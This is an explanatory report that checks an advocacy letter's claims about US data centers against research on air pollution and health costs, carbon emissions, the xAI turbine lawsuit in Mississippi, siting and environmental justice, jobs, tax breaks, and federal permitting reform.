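Backup generators emit a lot of pollution for each hour they run, but they rarely run. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, report that data center generators in Northern Virginia had permits to emit about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at the end of 2024. Most of these generators meet the older Tier 2 emissions standard and lack the exhaust treatment found on Tier 4 models. In 2023, Virginia's data center generators emitted only about 7 percent of what their permits allowed, mostly during tests. An operator often tests a generator for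 10 to 20 hours a year.

A long blackout would cause much more pollution. If all the Northern Virginia generators reached their permit limits, they would emit more than half as much nitrogen oxide as all sources in the region normally emit in a year. A state report found that a data center in an extended outage could reach its annual limit within days. Routine emissions could rise even without blackouts, because the EPA has clarified that operators may run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year to help the grid under certain conditions.

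### The estimate of 1,300 deaths

The signatories write that by 2030 air pollution from data centers "could cause up to 1,300 premature deaths annually" and nearly $20 billion in health costs. The likely source is an earlier version of *The Unpaid Toll*, a paper by Han, Wu and colleagues. The current version gives almost the same numbers for 2028, but only if data centers grow at the top of the range that Shehabi and colleagues forecast.

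The researchers divided the country into 14 grid regions and estimated what share of each region's electricity data centers use. If data centers used 5 percent of a region's electricity, the researchers assigned them 5 percent of the pollution from its power plants. They then added emissions from backup generators, assuming these emit 10 percent of what their permits allow.

They entered the results into COBRA, an EPA model that estimates how pollution spreads, how many people in each county become ill or die, and what those outcomes cost. The table gives the central estimates, with low and high estimates in parentheses. The last column compares data centers with all fuel burning except in vehicles, including power plants, factories and home heating.

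| Year and growth | Data center electricity | Deaths per year | Health cost per year | Share of health cost from US fuel burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion ($5.0–8.3 billion) | 1.3% |
| 2028, low growth | 325 TWh | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion ($8.9–14.4 billion) | 2.0% |
| 2028, high growth | 580 TWh | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion ($16.0–25.9 billion) | 3.5% |

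These are model estimates, not counts of actual deaths. The ranges in parentheses mostly reflect disagreement about how deadly a given amount of pollution is, and they leave out other uncertainties. COBRA's forecasts of power plant emissions assume the regulations in force in May 2018, but regulations and plants have changed since. The method also gives data centers an average share of each region's pollution, so the true effect could be larger if new demand keeps open a coal plant that would otherwise have closed. The estimates exclude gas plants built at data centers because these were still uncommon.

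Newer forecasts of electricity use make the signatories' number look reasonable. Smith and colleagues' central forecast for 2028 falls between the two growth cases and would imply about 1,000 deaths and $17 billion in costs. Their central forecast for 2030 would imply about 1,400 deaths if each kilowatt-hour caused as much pollution as in the 2028 estimates.

Power plants account for 92 percent of these deaths in the high-growth case, so most would not result from living beside a data center. Several counties in West Virginia have some of the highest health costs per household, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in Virginia. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average. By comparison, the researchers attribute 13 to 19 deaths a year nationwide to Virginia's backup generators.

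### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The letter's main example of local air pollution is xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The dispute began in Memphis, where xAI started running gas turbines at its Colossus data center in 2024 without an air permit. The company said it did not need one for temporary equipment. In July 2025, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

By then, xAI was planning a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, for a second Memphis data center called Colossus 2. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the Southaven turbines would not need permits either, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

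The signatories write that the NAACP had threatened to sue xAI over the plant. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued in April 2026. They allege that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that by April the plant had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

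According to the NAACP, the Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A stationary plant with those emissions would far exceed the threshold for a major source under New Source Review, which is at most 250 tons. All the data center generators in Northern Virginia together emitted roughly 900 tons, if they ran at the statewide rate of 7 percent of their permit limits. The comparison is imperfect because the Southaven figure is for potential emissions, while the Virginia figure is an estimate of actual emissions.

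Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a much higher figure for alleged emissions, more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. This figure and the lower one may cover different numbers of turbines or operating hours. Both are allegations, and the court has not decided how much the plant emits.

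The NAACP sued under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law against polluters. The Justice Department entered the case on xAI's side and claimed the power to end it. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi allowed the government to take part but refused to let it end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice called citizen suits "an essential backstop" when regulators fail to act.

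The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). Separately, xAI tried to pause the case by telling a federal appeals court that the military relies on its Grok AI model for targeting (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

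On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the NAACP could sue under the act, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits unconstitutionally take over the president's power to enforce the law, reasoning that the plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf".

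For other developers, the most important part of the ruling is Brown's finding that the turbines, though mounted on trailers, were not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. The state regulator had told xAI otherwise, but the court did not have to accept the regulator's view. If higher courts agree, a developer in Mississippi will not be able to avoid an air permit by leaving its turbines on trailers. Courts in other states with similar rules could reach the same conclusion.

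As of early November, the case was going ahead, and Brown had not decided whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act. Residents of the suburb have also filed a proposed class action arguing that noise from the plant lowers their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

### How much carbon data centers emit

The signatories write that data centers released 105 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2023. The number comes from *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2,132 data centers operating between September 2023 and August 2024. The researchers estimated how much electricity each site used and where it came from. Their total includes other greenhouse gases and equals 2.18 percent of US emissions in 2023.

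The signatories also say that 56 percent of data centers run on fossil fuels and diesel backup generators, but the study found that 56 percent of data centers' electricity comes from fossil fuels. The mistake matters because data centers that buy grid power usually get a mix of sources, so nearly all of them depend on fossil fuels to some extent. International Energy Agency data cited by Pew support the study's figure, showing that gas supplied over 40 percent of data centers' electricity in 2024 and coal about 15 percent.

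The total is more disputed. Shehabi and colleagues estimated 61 million metric tons for 2023, just over half of Guidi and colleagues' estimate. Most of the gap comes from how much carbon each team attributes to a kilowatt-hour of data centers' electricity. Guidi and colleagues found that it was 48 percent more than the US average, while Shehabi and colleagues found that it was slightly less, 0.34 kilograms compared with 0.35.

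Shehabi and colleagues assumed that every data center used the average power mix of its regional grid. They could not account for companies' contracts to buy clean power or for electricity generated on site. A newer study of 403 hyperscale sites by Guidi and colleagues did not resolve this uncertainty. It estimated emissions of 37 to 54 million metric tons from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, or about 0.54 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Based on the evidence, a fair range for 2023 emissions would be 61 to 105 million metric tons, but the signatories give only the top figure.

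They also write that these emissions had jumped 300 percent since 2018, or quadrupled. That is hard to reconcile with data centers' electricity use, which Shehabi and colleagues estimate rose about 130 percent, from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023. Emissions could have quadrupled only if the electricity had become much dirtier, but the US grid became cleaner over those years.

The signatories' forecast that electricity demand will grow another 300 percent by 2030 is closer to current estimates. The central forecast from Smith and colleagues implies growth of about 270 percent from 2023, and their high case is well above 300 percent. The central forecast would mean about 220 million tons of emissions in 2030 at 0.34 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, or about 350 million at 0.54 kilograms.

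### Shares of the 2035 climate target

The signatories say data centers could account for 10 percent of the economy-wide emissions allowed under the US climate target for 2035, and 44 percent of those allowed from power plants. These figures come from a report by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the letter's lead groups, and are for a future in which data centers run mainly on gas.

The percentages are shares of the emissions that would remain if the country met its climate target, a much smaller total than today's. The Biden administration set that target in December 2024, promising to cut net greenhouse gas emissions 61 to 66 percent below their 2005 level. That would leave roughly 2.3 to 2.6 billion tons a year, 10 percent of which is about 250 million tons. The 44 percent figure is high mainly because power plants would have to cut their emissions deeply to meet the target.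 It does not mean that data centers will produce 44 percent of the power sector's actual emissions.

A rough calculation suggests that the Center's 10 percent figure is plausible if data centers' demand for power keeps growing and gas supplies most of it. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so data centers would need around 600 terawatt-hours of gas power a year to emit 250 million tons. The central forecast for their total power use in 2030 is already above that. But federal policy no longer follows the target, since President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

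### New gas plants for data centers

The signatories write that the "vast majority" of hyperscale data centers are set to run primarily on gas. This describes planned on-site power better than it describes the industry as a whole. Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), written with the Better Data Center Project, estimates that gas will provide about 80 percent of the electricity from dedicated power projects for data centers over the next five years. But the industry count that Lawson and colleagues cite suggests that only about a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on power generated on site.

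Earthjustice counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity, equal to 23 percent of peak US electricity demand in 2025. Nine of the proposed projects are 4.5 gigawatts or larger, and if developers built them all, they would be nine of the ten largest power plants in the country. Earthjustice opposes this growth in gas power, but its count draws on three other research groups' lists of projects.

Many of the plants on the list will probably never open, given how little of the announced on-site power was running by mid-2026. If developers built all 177 gigawatts and ran them at 60 percent of capacity, the plants would emit about 370 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, six times what Shehabi and colleagues estimated for all data centers in 2023. A tenth of that capacity would emit about 37 million tons. These estimates assume efficient plants and leave out methane leaks from wells and pipelines.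 Small turbines, like those on trailers, usually burn more gas for the same electricity.

An efficient on-site gas plant emits only slightly more carbon per kilowatt-hour than the average US grid. The larger climate concern is that the plant can run for decades, while the grid may become cleaner. Switching from the grid to on-site gas immediately changes where air pollution is released, because exhaust that might have come from a distant power plant now comes from beside the data center.

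## Who lives near data centers, and who gains from them?

Exhaust from a data center's on-site gas plant reaches the people who live beside it. The April letter's signatories write that data centers, like fossil fuel infrastructure, are "disproportionately sited in low-income communities and communities of color". Civil rights groups make a similar comparison to highways and refineries, according to Axios' *AI boom fuels "environmental justice" fears in communities of color* (2025). National studies do not support the income claim. They give some support to the race claim for existing data centers, but not for planned ones.

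### The footnote

The signatories write that "nearly half" of US data centers are in these communities. According to a footnote in the text that Friends of the Earth published, 45.2 percent of data centers are in census tracts that score above the median on the Environmental Justice Index, and 54.8 percent are in tracts that score below it. A census tract is part of a county and has about 4,000 residents on average.

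The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a sister agency built the Environmental Justice Index to find places where pollution, social disadvantage and illness add up. *Technical Documentation for the 2024 Environmental Justice Index* (McKenzie, Freelander and colleagues, 2024) explains how it combines 36 factors. Each census tract gets a rank from 0 to 1 for social vulnerability, which covers factors such as race and housing costs, and another for environmental burden. It also gets 0.2 points for each of five chronic health conditions that is unusually common there. Analysts add the three numbers, and a tract's final score is its percentile rank on the total, so about half of all tracts score above 0.5.

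If developers had picked tracts at random, about 50 percent of data centers would be in the higher-scoring half. In the signatories' own figures, the share is 45.2 percent, which is slightly lower and contradicts their claim.

The index is also a poor test of that claim because it mixes race and income with pollution and health. A tract that ranks 0.3 for social vulnerability and 0.95 for environmental burden, and where two of the five conditions are common, would score 1.65. A tract that ranks 0.9 and 0.1, and where three of the conditions are common, would score 1.6. The first tract would score higher even though its residents are much less disadvantaged.

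The signatories also link to Barrow's (2025) article for the Consumer Federation of America, *How the Bipartisan Dirty Data Center Boom is Leaving Taxpayers Without Power*. Barrow reports that a national study found data centers were not disproportionately located in high-scoring tracts overall. She still sees a strong link with social vulnerability, because nearly half of data centers are in tracts above the national median on that measure. But half of all tracts are above the median, so "nearly half" is again no more than we would expect by chance.

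### Better evidence on siting

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, a working paper by the economists Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), matches data center locations nationwide to the 2020 characteristics of their census tracts. The table shows averages for tracts where data centers opened or are due to open in each period.

| Census tracts | Median income | Poverty rate | Non-Hispanic white | Rural population |
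|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center opened 2010–2023 | $95,216 | 14% | 50% | 8% |
| Data center opened 2024–2025 | $112,908 | 9% | 55% | 22% |
| Data center planned 2026–2030 | $91,608 | 11% | 60% | 41% |
| No data center | about $85,700 | 14% | 58% | about 23% |

In every period, tracts with data centers have higher incomes than tracts without them, and their poverty rates are the same or lower. The white share of the population is 8 percentage points lower in tracts with older sites than in the rest of the country, but slightly higher in tracts with planned sites. Part of the gap at the older sites probably exists because companies built in cities and suburbs, which are less white than rural areas. The economists compared these tracts with the whole country, not with other neighborhoods in the same city.

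The figures for planned sites come from company announcements up to March 2026, and companies will not build every site. If the pattern holds, more of the disputes over data centers will take place in rural communities. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues point out that these communities probably have fewer planners and lawyers to negotiate with a large company. This is also a fairness problem, but it differs from the one the signatories describe.

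*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) covers the roughly 4 million people who live within a mile of 550 EPA-regulated data centers, just under 10 percent of all US data centers. These neighbors were disproportionately people of color but usually not disproportionately poor, which fits the figures for older sites. They also breathed dirtier air than the typical American, but the pollution data cover all sources, so they do not show how much comes from data centers.

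Developers mostly look for power. A peer-reviewed study in *Nature Cities*, described in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Inside the Urban Machine*, found that local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of where data centers are. Closed coal plants also attract data centers because the power lines remain. The study found that 97.5 percent of 4,283 data centers were in metropolitan areas or around smaller cities. This is compatible with the move to rural tracts, since the official boundaries of these areas follow county lines and include a lot of farmland.

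National averages can hide unfair patterns within a state. The signatories write that nearly a third of California's data centers are in the state's "most polluted neighborhoods". The figure appears to come from *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* (Marrinan, 2025), which found that nearly a third of existing and planned sites are in the 10 percent of areas with the most diesel pollution. That is about three times the share expected by chance, though it covers only one pollutant. Marrinan cautions that the overlap does not show that data centers caused the pollution or poor health. Industrial zoning may explain some of the overlap. A company is building a 36-megawatt data center in Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighborhood that is mostly Black, Latino and Asian American. Nearly 38 percent of the land there is zoned for industry, compared with about 7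 percent citywide.

In Washington state, the environmental justice group Front and Centered found that more than half of 81 data centers were in the tracts with the highest shares of people of color, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers Are Located in Environmental*. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or higher on the state's map of health disparities. The map divides tracts into ten equal groups, so about 40 percent of data centers would be in tracts scoring that high if they were placed at random among tracts.

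Canary Media's *After a white town rejected a data center* describes developers in South Carolina who turned to a Black area after a mostly white town refused them. In Memphis, xAI built its data center in a historically Black neighborhood that already had an oil refinery and a steel mill. These cases do not establish a national pattern, but a national average can hide what happens in particular communities.

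### Who lives near the power plants

The signatories would have a stronger case about the gas plants that companies plan to build for data centers. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, identified 74 of these plants, including 32 in Texas and 10 in Ohio. About 560,000 people live within three miles of the 67 plants that the group could analyze, and 40 percent of those people are in low-income households. About 30 percent of Americans have low incomes by the EPA's usual definition, which is an income below twice the poverty line. If the group used that definition, the plants' neighbors are poorer than average.

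Bird and colleagues also found that 62 of 70 plants were in counties where life expectancy is below the national average of 77.1 years. In Mingo County, West Virginia, it is 11 years below average. The count of 62 overstates the pattern, because large cities and suburbs raise the national average and many small rural counties fall below it. Still, life expectancy in the plants' counties is a substantial two to three years below the national average.

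Relatively few people live close to most of these plants. On average, about 8,400 people live within three miles of each one, while the data centers in Hampton and Nost's sample have about 7,300 people within one mile. Companies that move to less populated places expose fewer people, but those people may already be poorer and less healthy.

A study of who lives beside data centers will miss most of the people harmed by pollution from the existing grid. Han and colleagues estimate that exhaust from Virginia's backup generators costs the average household about $100 a year in health damage in Fairfax City and $58 in Falls Church, both wealthy suburbs of Washington, DC. The much larger damage from power plants is heaviest in places such as West Virginia, one of the poorest states. The researchers also found that data centers' health costs are generally highest in counties where other fuel burning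 already does the most harm.

Choosing different sites for data centers might help some of the people exposed to their pollution. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues attribute 97 percent of the projected growth in pollution damage from 2024 to 2030 to the number and size of new data centers, and about 3 percent to changes in location. They conclude that steering companies to cleaner regions would achieve little. But their calculation covers only the locations companies have announced, not those a government could require. Holland and colleagues, whose regional figures they use, estimate that one extra megawatt-hour of electricity causes about $4 in local air pollution damage in the cleanest region and $17 in the dirtiest.

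### Mines, tribal land and wildlife

The signatories write that 97 percent of US nickel, 89 percent of copper, 79 percent of lithium and 68 percent of cobalt reserves and resources are within 35 miles of Native American reservations. They link to the investment research firm MSCI, which published the figures in an analysis of metals for the energy transition. The figures don't measure how much of these metals data centers need, and the signatories give no estimate.

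The signatories name copper, arsenic and platinum as ingredients of data center hardware, so only copper is on both lists. Nickel goes mainly into stainless steel, and lithium and cobalt go mainly into batteries, largely for electric vehicles. Data centers also use batteries for backup power, but a mine near a reservation might well open without demand from data centers. The signatories add that 600,000 Indigenous people live within 6.2 miles of an abandoned mine. This is evidence of what mining has already done to tribal communities and a good reason to examine new mines carefully, but it does not establish that data centers will increase chronic illness in those communities, as the signatories predict.

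The signatories warn that data centers and their roads and power lines break habitat into isolated pieces. They cite California's mountain lions, which roads and development in general have cut off from one another. If all of the nearly 3,000 data centers that companies were building or planning in December 2025 took up 200 acres each, they would cover only about 0.03 percent of US land. But a single campus can destroy a wetland or block a migration route, and this becomes more likely as developers move to rural land. The signatories' proposal to reward building on previously developed land would reduce this risk, but that land is often in the industrial neighborhoods they also want to protect.

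### Jobs

Building a data center employs many more people than running it. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, employed over 1,500 construction workers and will need about 100 permanent staff, according to Barrow. Latitude Media's *Data center jobs aren't at servers, they're in energy* gives an industry benchmark of 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts for the most automated campuses. At that rate, a 500-megawatt campus would employ 125 to 200 operators.

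The industry's own figures show the same imbalance. A study for the Maryland Tech Council, quoted in Nature Forward's *Data Centers are said to create jobs, but people need to know*, estimates that building a typical 800,000-square-foot data center supports over 5,000 jobs across the state, including indirect ones, while running it supports nearly 500. The flyer *America Needs Data Centers* (2026) promises "hundreds of construction trade jobs" per hyperscale site. These temporary jobs are the main attraction for building trades unions because their members can move from one project to the next, while a town has only one project.

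The signatories rely on Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026), which compares investment and jobs in Virginia's records of company announcements. Since 1990, data centers there have created one permanent job for every $13 million invested. Since 2020, the figure has been $54 million, compared with $322,000 in other industries. Figures from the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a pro-industry group, work out to $16.7 million per job through 2023, which roughly agrees with the long-run figure in *Artificial Jobs*. In Iowa, a $576 million project was required to create 31 jobs, or one per $18.6 million, according to Gigafact (2026).

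Investment per job is not always a useful measure. The money is private, and most of it buys computer hardware that is made elsewhere and replaced every five to seven years. A low number of jobs per dollar harms a town only if the town gave something up to get those jobs, such as tax revenue, water or land that another employer would have used.

The national totals differ much more. Food & Water Watch estimates that as few as 23,000 people had permanent data center jobs in 2024. The accounting firm PwC, in a report for the Data Center Coalition, counted 603,000 direct jobs in 2023, and 4.7 million when it included the jobs they support. PwC used an official industry category that also covers web hosting and other data services. Virginia has about a third of the country's data center capacity but only 4 percent of the jobs in that category, so most of those jobs must be outside data centers.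 Food & Water Watch assumed that data centers everywhere employ as many people per megawatt as Virginia's do. Its estimate could be too low if smaller sites in other states need more staff for their size, but it is probably much closer to the truth than PwC's.

In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a large data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. Counties with data centers were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison with other counties could mistake that growth for an effect of the data center. They found that data processing jobs rose 56 percent over the first decade, and that the total gain in a typical county was roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. Home prices rose 2 to 5 percent, which helps owners and hurts people who rent or hope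 to buy.

An earlier version of the study was more favorable. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* quotes it as finding a 4 to 5 percent rise in total private employment and a 3 to 4 percent rise in wages. The economists revised these results after expanding their sample, so the new results may change too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and the authors say this did not influence their findings.

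Other researchers find larger gains. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech estimate that county employment rises about 3.5 percent after a data center opens, with metropolitan areas benefiting more than rural ones, according to Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. In a county with 50,000 jobs, that would be 1,750 more, about ten times the Brookings estimate. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting job growth, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. The signatories are right that the sites have few permanent jobs, but it is still unclear whether data centers bring many other jobs to the area.

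### Tax revenue and tax breaks

A large data center campus can become one of a county's biggest taxpayers, mainly through property tax on its buildings and equipment. For a small county, that revenue can be worth more than the jobs. But many states exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings. Food & Water Watch puts the state's permanent data center workforce at about 7,600, so the exemption cost roughly $210,000 per job that year. Using the industry's count of 12,140 workers, the cost was about $130,000 per job.

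AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites the research group Good Jobs First, which found that at least ten states lose more than $100 million a year to data center tax breaks. The few states that have calculated their returns lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they give up in sales tax. A county can still gain money if it collects the property tax while the state bears most of the exemption's cost. Local officials may therefore have good reason to welcome a project that loses money for the state as a whole.

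An exemption makes sense only if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere. Brookings found that incentives equaled about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, where companies cared more about power, land and fiber-optic lines. Such a small discount probably changes few decisions about where to build. Incentives equaled 62 percent of investment in counties with colocation sites, so they may matter more there, though these sites bring fewer jobs.

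West Virginia is especially favorable to developers. Bird and colleagues report that the state taxes data centers on only their "salvage value" and bars local governments from controlling them through zoning. In Tucker County, which has about 7,000 residents, Fundamental Data plans a gas plant of over 1.6 gigawatts for a data center. Its representative, Casey Chapman, told three US senators that he chose the area partly for its gas and water. He also mentioned the absence of local zoning and permitting rules that "add cost and time" elsewhere. His account is direct evidence that weak local control can attract a project.

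### Secrecy and lobbying

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before they share their plans. An official who signs may be unable to tell residents which company is coming or how much power and water it wants. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as keeping land prices from jumping before they buy. But if the agreement lasts until the zoning hearing, residents have little time to study the project. The letter's signatories accuse developers of using such agreements and trade secrecy claims to hide "critical information". They cite reporting by NBC News but do not say how many local governments have signed an agreement.

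Residents can struggle to get basic facts even when a project is public. In Tucker County, Fundamental Data told *The Wall Street Journal* that its campus could cover 10,000 acres, but its air permit application was for a plant on about 500 acres. Nikki Forrester, who speaks for the local opposition group, first learned from the company's reply to the senators that it also planned 1.3 gigawatts of solar power.

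The signatories write that data center developers and the AI industry are spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on lobbying, campaign contributions and public relations to influence public decisions. They do not break down that amount or say what period it covers, so readers cannot tell from it how much companies have spent trying to persuade Congress to speed up permits.

Federal permitting law reduces secrecy for only some projects. A full environmental impact statement gives residents notice before the agency decides, but a private project that needs no federal decision never gets one. Its neighbors have to rely on state permit files, local hearings and whatever the developer chooses to tell them.

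## The case for faster approval, and what federal review can prevent

Supporters of faster permitting argue that delay also does harm. They say that delaying data centers deprives the country of computing power and construction work, and that delaying power lines keeps clean electricity off the grid.

### The arguments for speed

The national security argument for faster approval is that delays may cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones or build abroad. Companies need large data centers to train and run advanced AI models, which the military also wants. *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), a report by the pro-energy advocacy group Power The Future, puts the argument bluntly: "Every project blocked here is a project Beijing builds unimpeded."

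That is an exaggeration, since a developer turned away by one county can try another. Permits may also not be the obstacle. The Congressional Research Service wrote in December 2025 that access to reliable electricity may be "the principal physical constraint" on data center growth. The China argument is therefore a stronger case for building power plants and power lines quickly than for shortening environmental studies of the data centers themselves.

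The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, also says data centers contributed $3.5 trillion to US GDP between 2017 and 2023, or about $500 billion a year. Contractors complain about how many approvals a data center needs. The Associated General Contractors, a construction trade group, counts more than a dozen federal statutes and regulatory frameworks that can apply to one.

Certainty is often as important to investors as speed, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. A company planning a $15 billion campus has to order equipment and sign up customers long before the campus opens. If nobody can tell whether a permit will take one year or five, lenders may charge more or decline to lend. Business groups made a similar case in Tomball Chamber's *Coalition Letter to Senate in Support of Comprehensive Permitting Reform*, asking for a "predictable" process.

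Building trades unions have a more immediate interest, since a late approval leaves their members waiting for the next construction job.

The argument about power lines appeals to some environmentalists. *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), by the climate advocacy group Evergreen Action, explains that an interstate gas pipeline needs siting approval only from FERC, while a high-voltage line needs approval from every state it crosses and usually gets a longer federal review. Permitting can take up to 17 years for a line and under three for a pipeline. The group estimates that the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its grid but built only about 300 in 2024. Data center developers turn to gas while wind and solar farms wait to connect to the grid.

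The comparison is between the slowest power lines and pipelines in general, and states cause some of the delay. But slow approval of a power line can clearly increase pollution. Business groups that favor clean energy made this case to Congress in April 2026, Utility Dive reported. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted a package covering power plants, pipelines and transmission. *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (Mackie, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We want to reform the process, not the standard." That distinction works for the Clean Air Act, which limits pollution, but NEPA consists only of process, so any change to the process changes what the law does.

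The last argument is about lawsuits. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, says in its *Permitting Reform Policy Solutions One Pager* (2025) that "unprincipled actors" use NEPA and the Clean Water Act to block projects they oppose on ideological grounds. Williams, a pipeline company, asks Congress in *America needs real permitting reform* to make such suits harder and to stop states from "weaponizing" Section 401 certification. Even a failed lawsuit can cause delays that make a developer lose its financing or customers, and the threat of a suit may lead officials to write longer studies than they otherwise would.

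### What the April letter assumes

The April signatories describe the harms of data centers and then ask Congress not to speed up approvals. In the text that Friends of the Earth published, they warn that rapid expansion "without environmental review" and other safeguards will "lock in decades of emissions". For faster federal approval to mean more harm, three premises have to hold:

1. Federal review applies to data centers, or to the infrastructure that serves them.
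2. Review changes projects for the better.
3. With less review, the harms would grow.

### How many data centers face federal review?

There appears to be no public count of data centers that have gone through NEPA review, but indirect evidence suggests few have. More than 4,200 data centers operate in the United States, according to an industry tracker cited by the Congressional Research Service, and most fall under state and local siting rules. The AI Now Institute, which wants tighter federal control of the industry, also says states and localities set much of the scope for development.

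The known federal cases are recent. The Energy Department selected four of its own sites for AI data centers in July 2025. In February 2026, the federal Permitting Council was about to take on a geothermal-powered data center project in California, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026). The Bureau of Land Management approved its Nevada site in June 2026. Data centers that fill only a small area of wetland usually need no new NEPA study.

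Lawsuits also suggest that NEPA applies to few data centers. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey of data center disputes by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found that most challenges concern local zoning. Opponents have also sued over inadequate environmental reviews, but the survey's examples rely on state laws in California, Wisconsin and Minnesota. The survey describes no NEPA suit against a data center, and opponents would probably have used NEPA if it applied to many of these projects.

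Power The Future says activist lawsuits stopped the Prince William Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion data center project in Virginia. A homeowners' association brought the case that overturned the project's three rezonings. A faster federal permitting law would not have saved the project, because the court objected to how the county handled public notice. Arnold & Porter explain that the court found the county had advertised proposed ordinances before the public could inspect them and had allowed too little time for feedback.

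Federal air rules cover many more data centers than NEPA does, because states apply them to generators and turbines on private land. The EPA has begun to loosen these rules without waiting for Congress. In January 2026 it published weaker standards for smaller "temporary" turbines, and in July it proposed ending the public notice requirement for minor New Source Review permits, which most data centers with diesel backup need.

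The agency also proposed to let developers build the non-emitting parts of a major source of air pollution before they have an air permit. On 30 June, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Jennifer McClellan, both Democrats, asked the agency to withdraw a proposal on early construction (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A regulator may find it harder to refuse a permit for the turbines once the buildings around them are standing.

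The signatories' best reply to the first premise is that federal review also covers the infrastructure that serves data centers. The Congressional Research Service gives several examples. A 4.5-gigawatt gas plant planned for data centers at Homer City, Pennsylvania, needs a pipeline connection that FERC must approve. Microsoft's plan to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island requires action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A geothermal project for Google in Utah needed federal approval to drill.

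This reply works better for pipelines and reactors than for gas plants. The signatories mention seven new gas plants in Louisiana that would power a single Meta data center. States decide where such plants go and issue their air permits, which are exempt from NEPA. Federal officials would study the plants only if something else, such as filling wetlands, required federal approval.

### How long reviews take

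Most federal energy reviews are short. Zapatka and Landau (2026) analyzed about 32,000 of them in *NEPA by the Numbers*, a paper for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. They found that 91 percent were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. Many exclusions cover research grants and administrative tasks, while a few full studies cover very large projects, so the percentage does not show how much construction avoids close study. The data also include few reviews by FERC or the Army Corps, the agencies that matter most for pipelines and wetlands.

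Full environmental impact statements take much longer. Those finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down 28 percent since 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council measured from the public notice of a study to the final statement, so its figure leaves out any earlier work and any later wait for the permit.

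Supporters of reform often cite a higher number, such as the 4.5-year average in Mackenzie and Ruiz's *No, NEPA really is a problem*. That figure is older, and a few reviews that last a decade can raise an average without affecting the median much. Still, agencies often miss their two-year deadline. Using the council's data, C3 News Magazine reports that only 39 percent of the statements completed since the 2023 amendments met it, compared with 29 percent before. Agencies had probably started many of the more recent statements before the deadline existed.

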